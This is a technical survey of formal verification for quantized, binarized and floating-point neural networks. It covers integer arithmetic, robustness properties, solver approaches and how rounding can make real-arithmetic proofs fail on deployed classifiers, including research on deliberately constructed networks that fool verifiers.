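# Formal verification of quantized and binarized neural networks

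## What quantized and binarized networks compute, and what it means to verify them

Formal verification of neural networks uses automated mathematical reasoning to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a stated set, not just the tested ones. Most verification tools analyze an idealized network that uses exact real arithmetic, which no computer runs. Small devices often run quantized neural networks, which compute with low-bit integers that represent fixed-point numbers, or binarized neural networks, which use one-bit weights and neuron values of +1 or −1. A property proved for the idealized network can fail to hold for the integer version, so a separate field works on proving properties of the deployed arithmetic bit for bit. The main obstacle is scaling these proofs to large networks.

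A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron after the input layer multiplies the previous layer's values by learned weights, sums the products, adds a learned constant (the bias) and passes the result through an activation function. The usual activation function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, and the class with the largest number is the network's answer.

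Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, and converting the trained network to lower precision saves memory and energy. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 28 GB at 32 bits per number, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, according to *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026). Microcontrollers have far less memory. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical memory footprint of machine learning on such chips at 64 to 256 kilobytes, and estimates that an 8-bit multiply-and-add uses about a twentieth of the energy of its 32-bit floating-point equivalent. Integer arithmetic also needs no floating-point unit, which takes up chip area and uses power. Cars use low precision too. Tesla, for example, designed its self-driving chip mainly to run 8-bit networks.

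### From real numbers to integers

The quantization rule has three steps: scale, round, clamp. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, which introduced a verifier of that name for multi-bit networks, a configuration fixes the total number of bits $Q$, the number of fractional bits $F$, and whether values carry a sign. A real number $u$ then becomes the integer

$$\hat{u} = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\lfloor 2^{F} \cdot u \rceil,\; C^{\mathrm{lb}},\; C^{\mathrm{ub}}\right)$$

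where $\lfloor \cdot \rceil$ means rounding to the nearest integer, and clamping replaces anything below $C^{\mathrm{lb}}$ or above $C^{\mathrm{ub}}$ by that limit. With a sign the limits are $-2^{Q-1}$ and $2^{Q-1}-1$; without one they are 0 and $2^{Q}-1$.

To quantize $u = 1.2345$ to 4 signed bits, 2 of them fractional, we multiply by $2^2$ to get 4.938 and round to 5. This is within the limits of −8 and 7, so clamping leaves it unchanged. The stored integer 5 represents 5/4 = 1.25, an error of 0.0155. Rounding with two fractional bits is off by at most 1/8, but the error from clamping has no such bound. For example, 3.1 scales to 12.4, rounds to 12, and is clamped to 7, which represents 1.75.

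The same steps recur inside every layer. Neuron $j$ of layer $i$ computes

$$\hat{y}^{\,i}_j = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\left\lfloor 2^{F_i}\sum_k \widehat{W}^{\,i}_{j,k}\,\hat{y}^{\,i-1}_k + 2^{F_{\mathrm{out}}-F_{\mathrm{b}}}\,\hat{b}^{\,i}_j \right\rceil,\; \mathrm{lb},\; C^{\mathrm{ub}}_{\mathrm{out}}\right)$$

The sum runs over integer weights and integer inputs, and the powers of two in front adjust the number of fractional bits. Multiplying a weight with $F_{\mathrm{w}}$ fractional bits by an input with $F_{\mathrm{in}}$ gives a product with $F_{\mathrm{in}}+F_{\mathrm{w}}$, but the layer must output a number with $F_{\mathrm{out}}$. So $F_i = F_{\mathrm{out}}-F_{\mathrm{in}}-F_{\mathrm{w}}$ in the first computing layer and $-F_{\mathrm{w}}$ in later ones, whose inputs already have $F_{\mathrm{out}}$ fractional bits. In hidden layers the lower limit lb is 0, which applies ReLU without extra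 computation. In the output layer, lb is the lower limit of the number format.

QVIP's running example has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. Each number has 6 bits, 4 of them fractional, so each layer divides its sums by 16. The real input (0.616, 0.114) becomes (10, 2). The first hidden neuron has weights 9 and −20 and computes (90 − 40)/16 = 3.125, which rounds to 3. The second has weights 24 and 17 and computes 17.125, which rounds to 17. The output neurons, with weights −12 and 10 and weights 13 and 7, compute 8.375 and 9.875, which round to 8 and 10. As fixed-point numbers these are 0.5 and 0.625, compared with 0.499 and 0.640 in the real-valued network, so both networks assign the input to the second class.

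Rounding rules differ between papers. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, use the same weighted sum, power-of-two shift and clamp, but round down, which would change the output in QVIP's example from (8, 10) to (8, 9). QVIP's encoding rounds ties up, so 2.5 becomes 3, whereas Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, round ties to the even integer and get 2. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, define a fixed-point arithmetic as a set of representable numbers together with a rounding mode and an overflow mode, and apply both modes after every operation rather than once per neuron. A verifier is therefore exact only for the arithmetic it assumes, and if its rounding differs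 from the chip's, it verifies a different network from the one the chip runs.

The formula is very close to what some chips compute. *ShiftQAT* (Buyuksolak, Okman and Ulkar, 2026) describes the rules that Analog Devices' MAX7800x accelerators impose: signed 8-bit neuron values, weights of 8, 4, 2 or 1 bits, integer-only arithmetic, and a single power-of-two shift per layer. ReLU outputs stay between 0 and 127. A network that breaks these rules will not compile for the device. Other platforms use a more general rule, which divides by an arbitrary scale $s$ and adds an integer offset, the zero-point $z$, before clamping. The power-of-two rule is the special case $s = 2^{-F}$ and $z = 0$.

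A network can be quantized after training or trained with quantization in mind. Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished network, usually after running a small data set through it to choose the ranges. This takes little compute, but the rounding errors add up from layer to layer, and accuracy tends to fall as the number of bits decreases. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there and can't guide training. The standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, computes the gradient as if rounding left the number unchanged. Buyuksolak and colleagues used quantization-aware training with 4-bit weights and 8-bit neuron values, and stayed within 2.9 percentage points of 32-bit accuracy on the ImageNet image-classification benchmark. Alsmann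 and colleagues point out that exact verification applies to the finished integer network, so the question is the same whichever method produced it.

### The binarized block

With one bit per number the layer formula gives way to a different construction. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, describe a binarized network as a chain of internal blocks followed by one output block. An internal block takes a vector of +1s and −1s and returns another, in three steps. A linear layer multiplies the inputs by weights of +1 or −1 and adds a bias. Batch normalization then shifts and rescales each sum $x$ to

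$$\alpha \cdot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \gamma$$

with a mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and two learned parameters $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Last comes the sign function, which returns +1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. The output block has a linear layer too, and then picks the class with the largest value, the first one in case of a tie.

The biases and normalization parameters are still real numbers, so "one bit" describes only the weights and the values passed between blocks. If a set bit stands for +1 and an unset bit for −1, the product of an input and a weight is +1 exactly when they agree, and the weighted sum over $n$ inputs is twice the number of agreements minus $n$. For example, with three inputs and one agreement, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1. Hardware can therefore avoid these multiplications and count set bits instead of adding signed numbers. In *FINN* (2016),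 a framework for running such networks on reprogrammable chips, a 128-bit counter used 376 of the chip's lookup tables, compared with 759 for a signed adder. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) put the memory saving over 32-bit networks at a factor of 32. Counting matters just as much for verification, because the condition that enough inputs agree with their weights is easy to express in logic.

### The verification question

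A verification problem has three ingredients: a condition $\varphi$ on inputs, a network $N$ with a fixed arithmetic, and a condition $\psi$ on outputs. The claim to be settled is

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \varphi(x) \text{ and } N(x) = y \text{ together imply } \psi(y)$$

Henzinger and colleagues insist that the claim specify a fixed arithmetic, because the same trained weights define different functions over the real numbers, in 32-bit floating point and in 8-bit integers, and the claim may hold for one and fail for another. In practice, a verifier searches for an input that satisfies $\varphi$ and whose output violates $\psi$. Such an input is a counterexample to the claim. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the claim.

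The standard property to verify is local robustness. $\varphi$ restricts the input to a region of radius $r$ around a given input, and $\psi$ requires that every input in the region receive the same class as the given one. For quantized networks, the region usually allows each coordinate to move by at most $r$ integer steps. For binarized networks, it may contain all inputs within Hamming distance $r$ of the original, meaning those that differ from it in at most $r$ positions. The maximum robustness radius is the largest $r$ for which the property holds.

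In QVIP's example, radius 4 around (10, 2) allows the first input to range from 6 to 14 and the second from 0 to 6, since unsigned inputs cannot go below zero. That gives 63 inputs, few enough to check them all. The network is not robust in this region. Even the neighbour (10, 3) fails, because both outputs equal 10 and the tie goes to the first class. The maximum robustness radius at (10, 2) is therefore 0. Checking every input quickly becomes infeasible as inputs grow. An image from MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset on which most of these tools report results, has 784 pixels. Letting each pixel change by at most one step up or down gives up to $3^{784}$ inputs, a number with 375 digits.

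A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Exact verification is sound and complete for the stated finite arithmetic. Testing can find violations but cannot prove that there are none.

Many tools give up completeness to gain speed. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and probably some that it cannot. If the whole set satisfies the property, so does the network. The simplest such method is interval analysis, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. In the example network, suppose the first input ranges from 8 to 12 and the second from 0 to 2. All 15 inputs receive the second class, but interval analysis cannot prove it. The method bounds one hidden neuron between 2 and 7 and the other between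 12 and 20, which allows the first output to be as high as 11 and the second as low as 7. Those outputs would require hidden values of 2 and 20 at once, and no input produces both. The only input that brings the second neuron to 20 puts the first at 4. The bounds are correct, but interval analysis computes them separately for each neuron and so does not record how the two values depend on each other.

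Qualitative verification, discussed so far, determines whether any input violates the property. Quantitative verification counts the inputs that do. In the 63-input region above, 35 inputs violate the property, or 56 percent. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on binarized networks, argue for counting because a misclassified neighbour almost surely exists in practice, so confirming that one exists is uninformative, and because safety standards for autonomous vehicles refer to failure rates. The argument is strongest for large regions, since in a small one a verifier may well prove that there are no violations, and a count then adds nothing.

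### The solvers

Exact methods usually translate the network, the input region and the negated property into a form that an existing general-purpose engine can handle, instead of searching through inputs directly.

- A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false makes a Boolean formula true. Binarized networks suit it well, as their values are already bits.
- An SMT solver extends a SAT solver with theories such as arithmetic on bit-vectors, which are bit strings of fixed length. It can express the additions, shifts and clamps of a multi-bit layer much as the processor carries them out.
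- Integer linear programming (ILP) looks for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. QVIP takes this route by writing each rounding step as a choice among intervals.
- A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a Boolean function as a graph that branches on one variable at a time and shares identical parts. Building the graph can be expensive, but counting the function's solutions afterwards takes time proportional to the graph's size, which is why BDDs lend themselves to quantitative questions.

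### Who does this work

Much of the research is connected to Fu Song's group at ShanghaiTech University. That work starts with *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a paper with Taolue Chen of Birkbeck, University of London, that presented a tool for binarized networks based on binary decision diagrams. QVIP followed in 2022, with East China Normal University and Singapore Management University as further partners. In 2023 Yedi Zhang, Song and Jun Sun published QEBVerif, which bounds how far quantization can move a network's output. Debbas and colleagues still treated it as the state of the art in November 2026. Song left ShanghaiTech in 2023, according to his own page, *Fu Song*, and is now a research professor at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists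 Yedi Zhang at the National University of Singapore and Sun at Singapore Management University. At IST Austria, Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and their co-authors developed the bit-vector approach and studied how hard the problem is in principle. Clark Barrett's group at Stanford works on both binarized and multi-bit networks, and Yedi Zhang co-authored its *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Kai Jia and Martin Rinard at MIT have worked on binarized networks and on the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic. Kuldeep Meel, a specialist in model counting (computing how many assignments make a formula true), helped apply approximate counting to binarized networks while at the National University of Singapore. He has been at Georgia Tech since November 2024.

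## Why a proof about real numbers can fail on the deployed network

The same weights define a different function in each arithmetic, and a proof covers only one of these functions. Henzinger and colleagues call each choice of arithmetic an interpretation of the network $f$, and write $[\![f]\!]_{\mathbb{R}}$ for the real-valued function and $[\![f]\!]_{\text{float32}}$ for the 32-bit floating-point one. Extending a proof from one function to another requires a further argument, but most verifiers just assume that $[\![f]\!]_{\text{float32}} \approx [\![f]\!]_{\mathbb{R}}$, because methods that reason about floating-point arithmetic directly are very slow. With only 4 to 8 bits per number, the difference from the real-valued function is not negligible.

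A single neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose a classifier has two classes and one input $x$, and the first class's score minus the second's is $0.63x - 0.6$. At $x = 1$ the difference is 0.03, so the real-valued network chooses the first class. Now suppose we round the weight and the bias to $F$ fractional bits, in a format wide enough that no value is clamped.

| Fractional bits $F$ | 0.63 becomes | 0.6 becomes | Score difference at $x = 1$ |
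|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 0 |
| 4 | 10/16 | 10/16 | 0 |
| 5 | 20/32 | 19/32 | 1/32 |

The claim "the first class has the larger score at $x = 1$" is true over the real numbers, true with 2 fractional bits, false with 3 and 4, and true again with 5. At 2 bits the weight rounds up and the bias rounds down, which widens the gap between them. At 3 and 4 bits both round to 0.625. Checking the claim on a coarser and a finer version of this network therefore doesn't show whether it holds for the versions in between.

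A real-number proof with a known margin can still carry over to the deployed network if someone also bounds the rounding error, which is the approach of tools such as QEBVerif. In this example, rounding to nearest moves each of the two constants by at most $2^{-(F+1)}$, so their difference moves by at most $2^{-F}$. When $F \geq 6$, that is less than 0.03, so the sign cannot change. In a network with several layers, the bound has to include the rounding of neuron values as well as weights. *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization* (Murthy, Das and Islam, 2019), an early attempt, used an SMT solver to compute how far a bounded change in the weights can move a class score on toy networks with two inputs. It did not include the rounding of neuron values.

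### Robustness can rise and fall with the number of bits

The same effect occurs in trained networks. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, constructed a small example and then measured a handwritten-digit classifier.

One path through the example network halves the input, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 3/2, truncating to $F$ fractional bits after each step. For the input 3/2, exact arithmetic gives 3/4, then 1/4, then 3/8. Three fractional bits can represent all of these numbers, so the 3-bit result is also 3/8. With two bits, the last product is truncated to 1/4. With one bit, 3/4 becomes 1/2 at the first step, the subtraction gives 1/2, and the product 3/4 is again truncated to 1/2. The outputs for one, two and three fractional bits are thus 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8, which neither rise nor fall consistently as precision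 increases, and a decision boundary between 1/4 and 3/8 separates the two-bit network from the other two. In the full example, which has a second output neuron, the two-bit network admits an attack within distance 1 of the input 3/2, while the one-bit and three-bit networks are robust there. Within distance 2 of the input 9/2, the two-bit network is robust and the other two admit attacks. Rounding to nearest can also produce this ordering, since 5/16 rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 with one, two and three fractional bits.

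Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. In floating point it classified 94.7 percent of test images correctly. After training, they rounded it to make versions with 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 bits, all with 8-bit input pixels. They then checked whether each version was robust on 300 test images, allowing every pixel to change by at most 1 for the first 200 images and by at most 2 for the rest. They used an exact bit-vector encoding for the quantized versions and Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, for the real-valued network. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, which left 244 for comparison.

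| Bits | Real-valued network robust, quantized not | Quantized network robust, real-valued not | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |

The first column of percentages shows the dangerous cases, in which a proof that the real-valued network is robust would be correct but an attacker could still fool the quantized network. At 6 bits this happened for a quarter of the images. Most of those cases appear to be plain errors, because the 6-bit network already misclassifies 26.6 percent of the unperturbed images, and its robust accuracy is only 3.7 points below its ordinary accuracy. At 9 and 10 bits, the two networks disagree on only one image in each direction (0.4 percent of the 244 images).

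More bits made the network more robust on average, but some images were robust in the 7-bit network and open to attack in the 9-bit and 10-bit ones. On images where both the real-valued and quantized networks were vulnerable, 6 percent of the attacks that Reluplex found on the real-valued network failed on the 7-bit version and 20 percent failed on the 10-bit version. Giacobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that higher precision calls for more targeted attacks, though the 20 percent is about 4 images out of 20. Reluplex also computes in floating point without tracking its own rounding errors, so its results on the real-valued network are slightly less certain than the exact results on the quantized ones.

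Even when run directly on the quantized network, a standard gradient-based attack missed vulnerable images at every width below 10 bits, including 1.6 percent of all images at 7 bits. Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide to robustness. The classifier passed 90 percent accuracy at 7 bits but needed 9 bits to reach 90 percent robust accuracy.

Rounding affected other properties more regularly. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a second network to predict students' mathematics scores from a few personal features, then computed the largest possible gap between the predictions for two students who differ only in gender. The exact gap was 22 points out of 100 at 6 bits, 17 at 7 bits, 16 at 8 bits, and 15 at both 9 and 10 bits. The mean test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 at every width, so ordinary testing would not have shown the change.

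### Floating-point sums depend on their order

A network that runs in 32-bit floating point is much closer to its real-valued ideal, but the ideal is still not what runs. A 32-bit float keeps 24 significant binary digits. From $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ up, neighbouring floats are 2 apart, so $2^{24} + 1$ has no representation and rounds back to $2^{24}$. Hence

$$(2^{24} + 1) + 1 = 2^{24}, \qquad 2^{24} + (1 + 1) = 2^{24} + 2.$$

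The two groupings are equal in real arithmetic and differ in the machine.

Rounding can also break properties that follow from simple algebra. With real numbers, the activation function SoftSign, $x/(|x|+1)$, never decreases as $x$ grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at about 15.0000029, which is three representable steps higher.

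The verifier rarely controls the order in which a sum is computed. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a protocol for checking neural-network computations across different machines, lists three sources of variation in deployed software: sums whose result depends on grouping, the fusing of several operations into one, and the scheduling of parallel work. Some tools recover the summation order of a given software and hardware stack by measurement. Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks, does not fix the order of operations, so the same file can give different outputs on different platforms.

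In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding error to find adversarial inputs for networks that a verifier had declared robust. They searched for inputs whose distance from the decision boundary is almost exactly the radius being verified. At such an input, a complete verifier can report robustness by a tiny margin, and a small rounding error then determines which class the running network assigns to a point at the edge of the region.

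Jia and Rinard studied networks trained in good faith. In *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) considered a designer who wants the verifier to be wrong. They built networks with a hidden trigger that changes the output, and the complete verifier, which modelled the arithmetic differently from how the networks ran, reported them robust. They argue that a designer can make the gap between modelled and actual behaviour arbitrarily large. They are concerned about certification, because a dishonest supplier has a reason to exploit this gap if an authority approves networks based on a verifier's result.

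How much this matters without an adversary is a separate question, and the best evidence comes from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray attacked a certifier that he had developed earlier with James Tobler and Hira Syeda. It issues a certificate, a proof of local robustness for one input, by a short calculation. Let $m_j(x)$ be the margin by which the winning class beats class $j$ at input $x$. A Lipschitz constant $L_j$ for this margin is a number such that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $L_j d$. If

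$$m_j(x) > L_j \cdot \varepsilon$$

for every competing class $j$, no input within distance $\varepsilon$ can change the answer. The certifier evaluates this test in exact fractions and comes with a machine-checked proof of correctness, but that proof assumes a network running in real arithmetic. Because $L_j$ usually overstates the network's sensitivity, one might hope that the slack absorbs the rounding.

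The slack is not always enough. Murray collected 30 false certificates for each of three trained networks, on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Their radii were between roughly $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, far below the 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 used in practice for these networks. At the practical radii, with ordinary 8-bit images, the search found none. It could have missed some, but the result suggests that false certificates have little practical importance for honestly trained 32-bit networks of this kind.

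Murray altered the weights of the same networks so that large quantities cancel exactly in real arithmetic but leave larger rounding errors in floating point. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found a differently classified image inside the certified region. The search also refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, the latter being 7.9 percent of those issued. A certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals, because they behave almost identically in real arithmetic.

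A real-valued verifier can also disagree with the deployed program harmlessly, by finding a counterexample that doesn't violate the property when the program runs. Manino and colleagues translated benchmarks from an annual verification competition into C programs and checked whether the counterexamples recorded by real-valued verifiers still worked. They had to drop 2 of the 208 problems with a known violation because none of the recorded counterexamples violated the property in the 32-bit program.

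### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier also computes in floating point, so rounding affects both the network and the proof. A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding outward. In the PyRAT verifier, described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), each operation produces two floating-point numbers, one at or below the exact result and one at or above it, so the final interval contains the value that exact real arithmetic would give. PyRAT offers this mode on CPUs but not GPUs, and users can turn it off for speed.

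*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this guarantee theoretical soundness and contrasts it with practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the output of the real-valued network, even though it computes the bound in floating point. A practically sound verifier bounds the output that the deployed network produces, in whatever environment it runs. The sum above shows why theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

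The exact value of $2^{24} + 1 + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 2, but a device that adds from left to right in 32-bit floats outputs 0. If a verifier adds the two ones first, every intermediate result is exact, so outward rounding does not widen the interval and the result is $[2, 2]$. This interval contains the exact value but not the device's output. If the verifier instead followed the device's order in the same precision, outward rounding would give $[0, 4]$, which contains both. In 64-bit precision, the interval is $[2, 2]$ in any order, so even following the device's order would not make it include the device's output.

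Szász and colleagues exploited this with networks that contain a hidden behaviour. In an earlier construction by Zombori and colleagues, a particular input triggered the behaviour. Here the trigger is the execution environment, for example the order of additions or the precision of the arithmetic. The network behaves well under the verifier's arithmetic but differently on the target machine. Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on such networks, and all were vulnerable, including approaches that had been considered provably sound, such as interval analysis and its refinements.

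They also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. Part of the difficulty is the number of environments, since each may add numbers in a different order. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a first-layer neuron in an MNIST network adds 784 products. A tool can't check every order one by one, so it needs either a guarantee about which order the device uses or a bound that holds for all of them.

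The result proves that networks can be built to deceive. It doesn't measure how often ordinary networks fail, though Murray's searches at practical radii suggest that the rate is low for 32-bit execution. Its importance depends on who supplies the weights. Theoretical soundness plus a comfortable margin may be adequate for a manufacturer checking its own network, but the constructed cases matter to a regulator examining someone else's. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) still describes the gap between soundness in theory and in implementation as significant.

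### Proofs that cover the floating-point execution

Another approach is to remove the variation instead of making the proof cover it. Some libraries make floating-point results reproducible, and some training methods log rounding decisions so that another machine can replay them exactly. According to *TAO*, both considerably reduce speed and require considerable engineering effort. They also only determine which function runs, and someone still has to verify that function.

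The most direct way to verify a deployed network is to verify its program. If the network exists as C code, its operations, their order and the number types are fixed, and general-purpose software verifiers are meant to reason about such code bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested whether they do with a benchmark of 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each program in advance, in some cases because they had tried every 32-bit input, in others by construction or from a working counterexample. The property to be checked holds in 450 programs and fails in 462. Eight software verifiers, including CBMC, ESBMC and CPAChecker, each had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

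On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs, a wrong one on 3 percent, and none on the rest. The wrong verdicts are the more serious problem, because the tools are meant to provide certainty and roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was false. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. One cause was the standard mathematical library, whose functions, such as the exponential, behave differently across implementations. Giving the verifiers explicit code for these functions helped little. The main comparison used the tools' 2024 versions. Manino and colleagues, who also help develop ESBMC, report that most tools improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared, and more moderately after the larger version came out in late 2025.

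Murray's answer to his own counterexamples gives up completeness and gains a great deal of speed. No Lipschitz constant describes the floating-point network, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-valued network and bounds separately how far the floating-point outputs can stray from the real ones. Write $\hat{m}_j(x)$ for the margin that the floating-point network produces. The new test is

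$$\hat{m}_j(x) - L_j\,\varepsilon - \left(E_j^{\text{centre}} + E_j^{\text{region}}\right) > 0.$$

The argument behind it goes from floating-point to real arithmetic and back. The real margin at $x$ can be smaller than the computed one by at most $E_j^{\text{centre}}$. Moving from $x$ to any other input in the region lowers the real margin by at most $L_j\varepsilon$. Returning to floating point at the new input lowers the margin by at most $E_j^{\text{region}}$, a bound that has to hold for every input in the region. If the margin is still positive after subtracting all three bounds, the running network gives the same answer throughout the region.

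The error terms come from a recursion over the layers. If $D_{\ell-1}$ bounds the deviation entering layer $\ell$, then

$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell, \qquad D_0 = 0,$$

where $\alpha_\ell$ is essentially the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and $\beta_\ell$ is the rounding error that the layer adds itself. The latter grows with the size of the neuron values and with the quantity $\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a neuron and $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding, $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit floats. For 784 inputs $\gamma_n$ is about 0.00005. The error model is valid only while no number exceeds the format's range, so the method checks for overflow at each layer before it computes the next bound.

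This bound on a neuron's sum holds for any order of summation, so the method covers one of the main differences between environments without listing the orders. It does not cover every difference, because fused operations, hardware-specific routines and reduced-precision accelerators can depart from the standard rules on which the error model is based.

The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray's method certified under 32-bit execution. HIGGS is a particle-physics data set, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits. The last column is for a variant that runs a 64-bit copy of the network before deployment and replaces some worst-case bounds with measurements.

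| Network | Radius | Real arithmetic assumed | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

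The drop is small except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are much larger relative to the certified radius. The ratio is about 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the 62-class EMNIST network. Rounding errors grow as the inputs get larger, and the margin that the test protects shrinks as the radius gets smaller. Network size does not explain the difference, since both networks have the same hidden layers, yet the CIFAR-10 network loses 27 points and the EMNIST network loses about 1.

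For the image networks, certifying one input took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The method rejected every false certificate from the earlier attacks. It certified no inputs on the deliberately altered networks, which avoids false certificates but gives no information about robustness. It was also useless in 16-bit floating point, where $u$ is $2^{-11}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the accumulated error bound for one neuron exceeds the size of the quantities the neuron adds up. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof.

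ERAN, an older verifier from ETH Zürich, also accounts for floating-point execution, and Murray compared the two tools. With 64-bit arithmetic, neither lost anything. With 32-bit arithmetic, ERAN's own single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Murray then gave ERAN a more lenient setting that undercounts the rounding. Under that setting, the number of inputs both correctly classified and certified was 99.6 percent of ERAN's real-arithmetic result on MNIST, 7.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 percent on 47-class EMNIST. For the measured variant of Murray's method, the figures were 99.9, 76.6 and 98.3 percent. The two tools certify differently shaped regions, so these figures are best read as each tool's loss to rounding, not as a ranking. ERAN attaches an error term to every product in its analysis, and these terms compound through the network, whereas Murray's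 method makes one deduction from the final margin.

A third approach uses mixed-integer linear programming. FMIPVerify, which Shifu Yang and colleagues presented in 2024, replaces floating-point operations with intervals of real numbers that contain every possible rounded result, then passes the resulting constraints to a solver. Yang and colleagues evaluated it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, using networks that were, according to Murray, at least an order of magnitude smaller than Murray's own.

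### What integer arithmetic gains

Quantized networks round much more coarsely than floating-point ones, but they are easier to describe in one respect. Integer addition is exact unless the result overflows, so the order of summation does not affect the total. The only inexact steps are the shift and the clamp at the end of each neuron, which come after the sum is complete. A network therefore cannot be designed to behave differently depending on the order of its additions.

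Integer sums in a quantized network can be regrouped without changing the result, provided the accumulator, the register that holds the running sum, is wide enough. According to Giacobbe and colleagues, a product of two $B$-bit numbers needs $2B$ bits, and adding $k$ of them needs another $\log_2 k$. With 8-bit numbers and 784 inputs, this comes to 26 bits after rounding up, which fits in a 32-bit register. Their bit-vector encoding regroups long sums in this way to help the solver. For a floating-point network, the regrouped formula would have described a different function.

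These sums can stay exact even in floating point. The largest total that 784 products of signed 8-bit numbers can reach is $784 \cdot 128^2 = 12{,}845{,}056$, which is below $2^{24}$. A 32-bit float represents every whole number up to that limit, so a graphics chip that simulates such a layer in floating point gets the exact sum regardless of the order of addition. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the largest possible total exceeds the limit, so an exact sum is no longer guaranteed.

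If the accumulator is too narrow, the result depends on how the hardware handles overflow. Arithmetic that wraps around, so that the largest number is followed by the smallest, can give a wrong total, but the total is the same in every order of addition. With arithmetic that saturates, stopping at the largest representable number, the total can depend on the order. In saturating 8-bit arithmetic, $(100 + 100) - 100$ is $127 - 100 = 27$, while $100 + (100 - 100)$ is 100. A verifier for saturating hardware must therefore model the order of operations. If the software rescales neuron values with floating-point multiplications between integer layers, the verifier must also model exactly how those multiplications are carried out.

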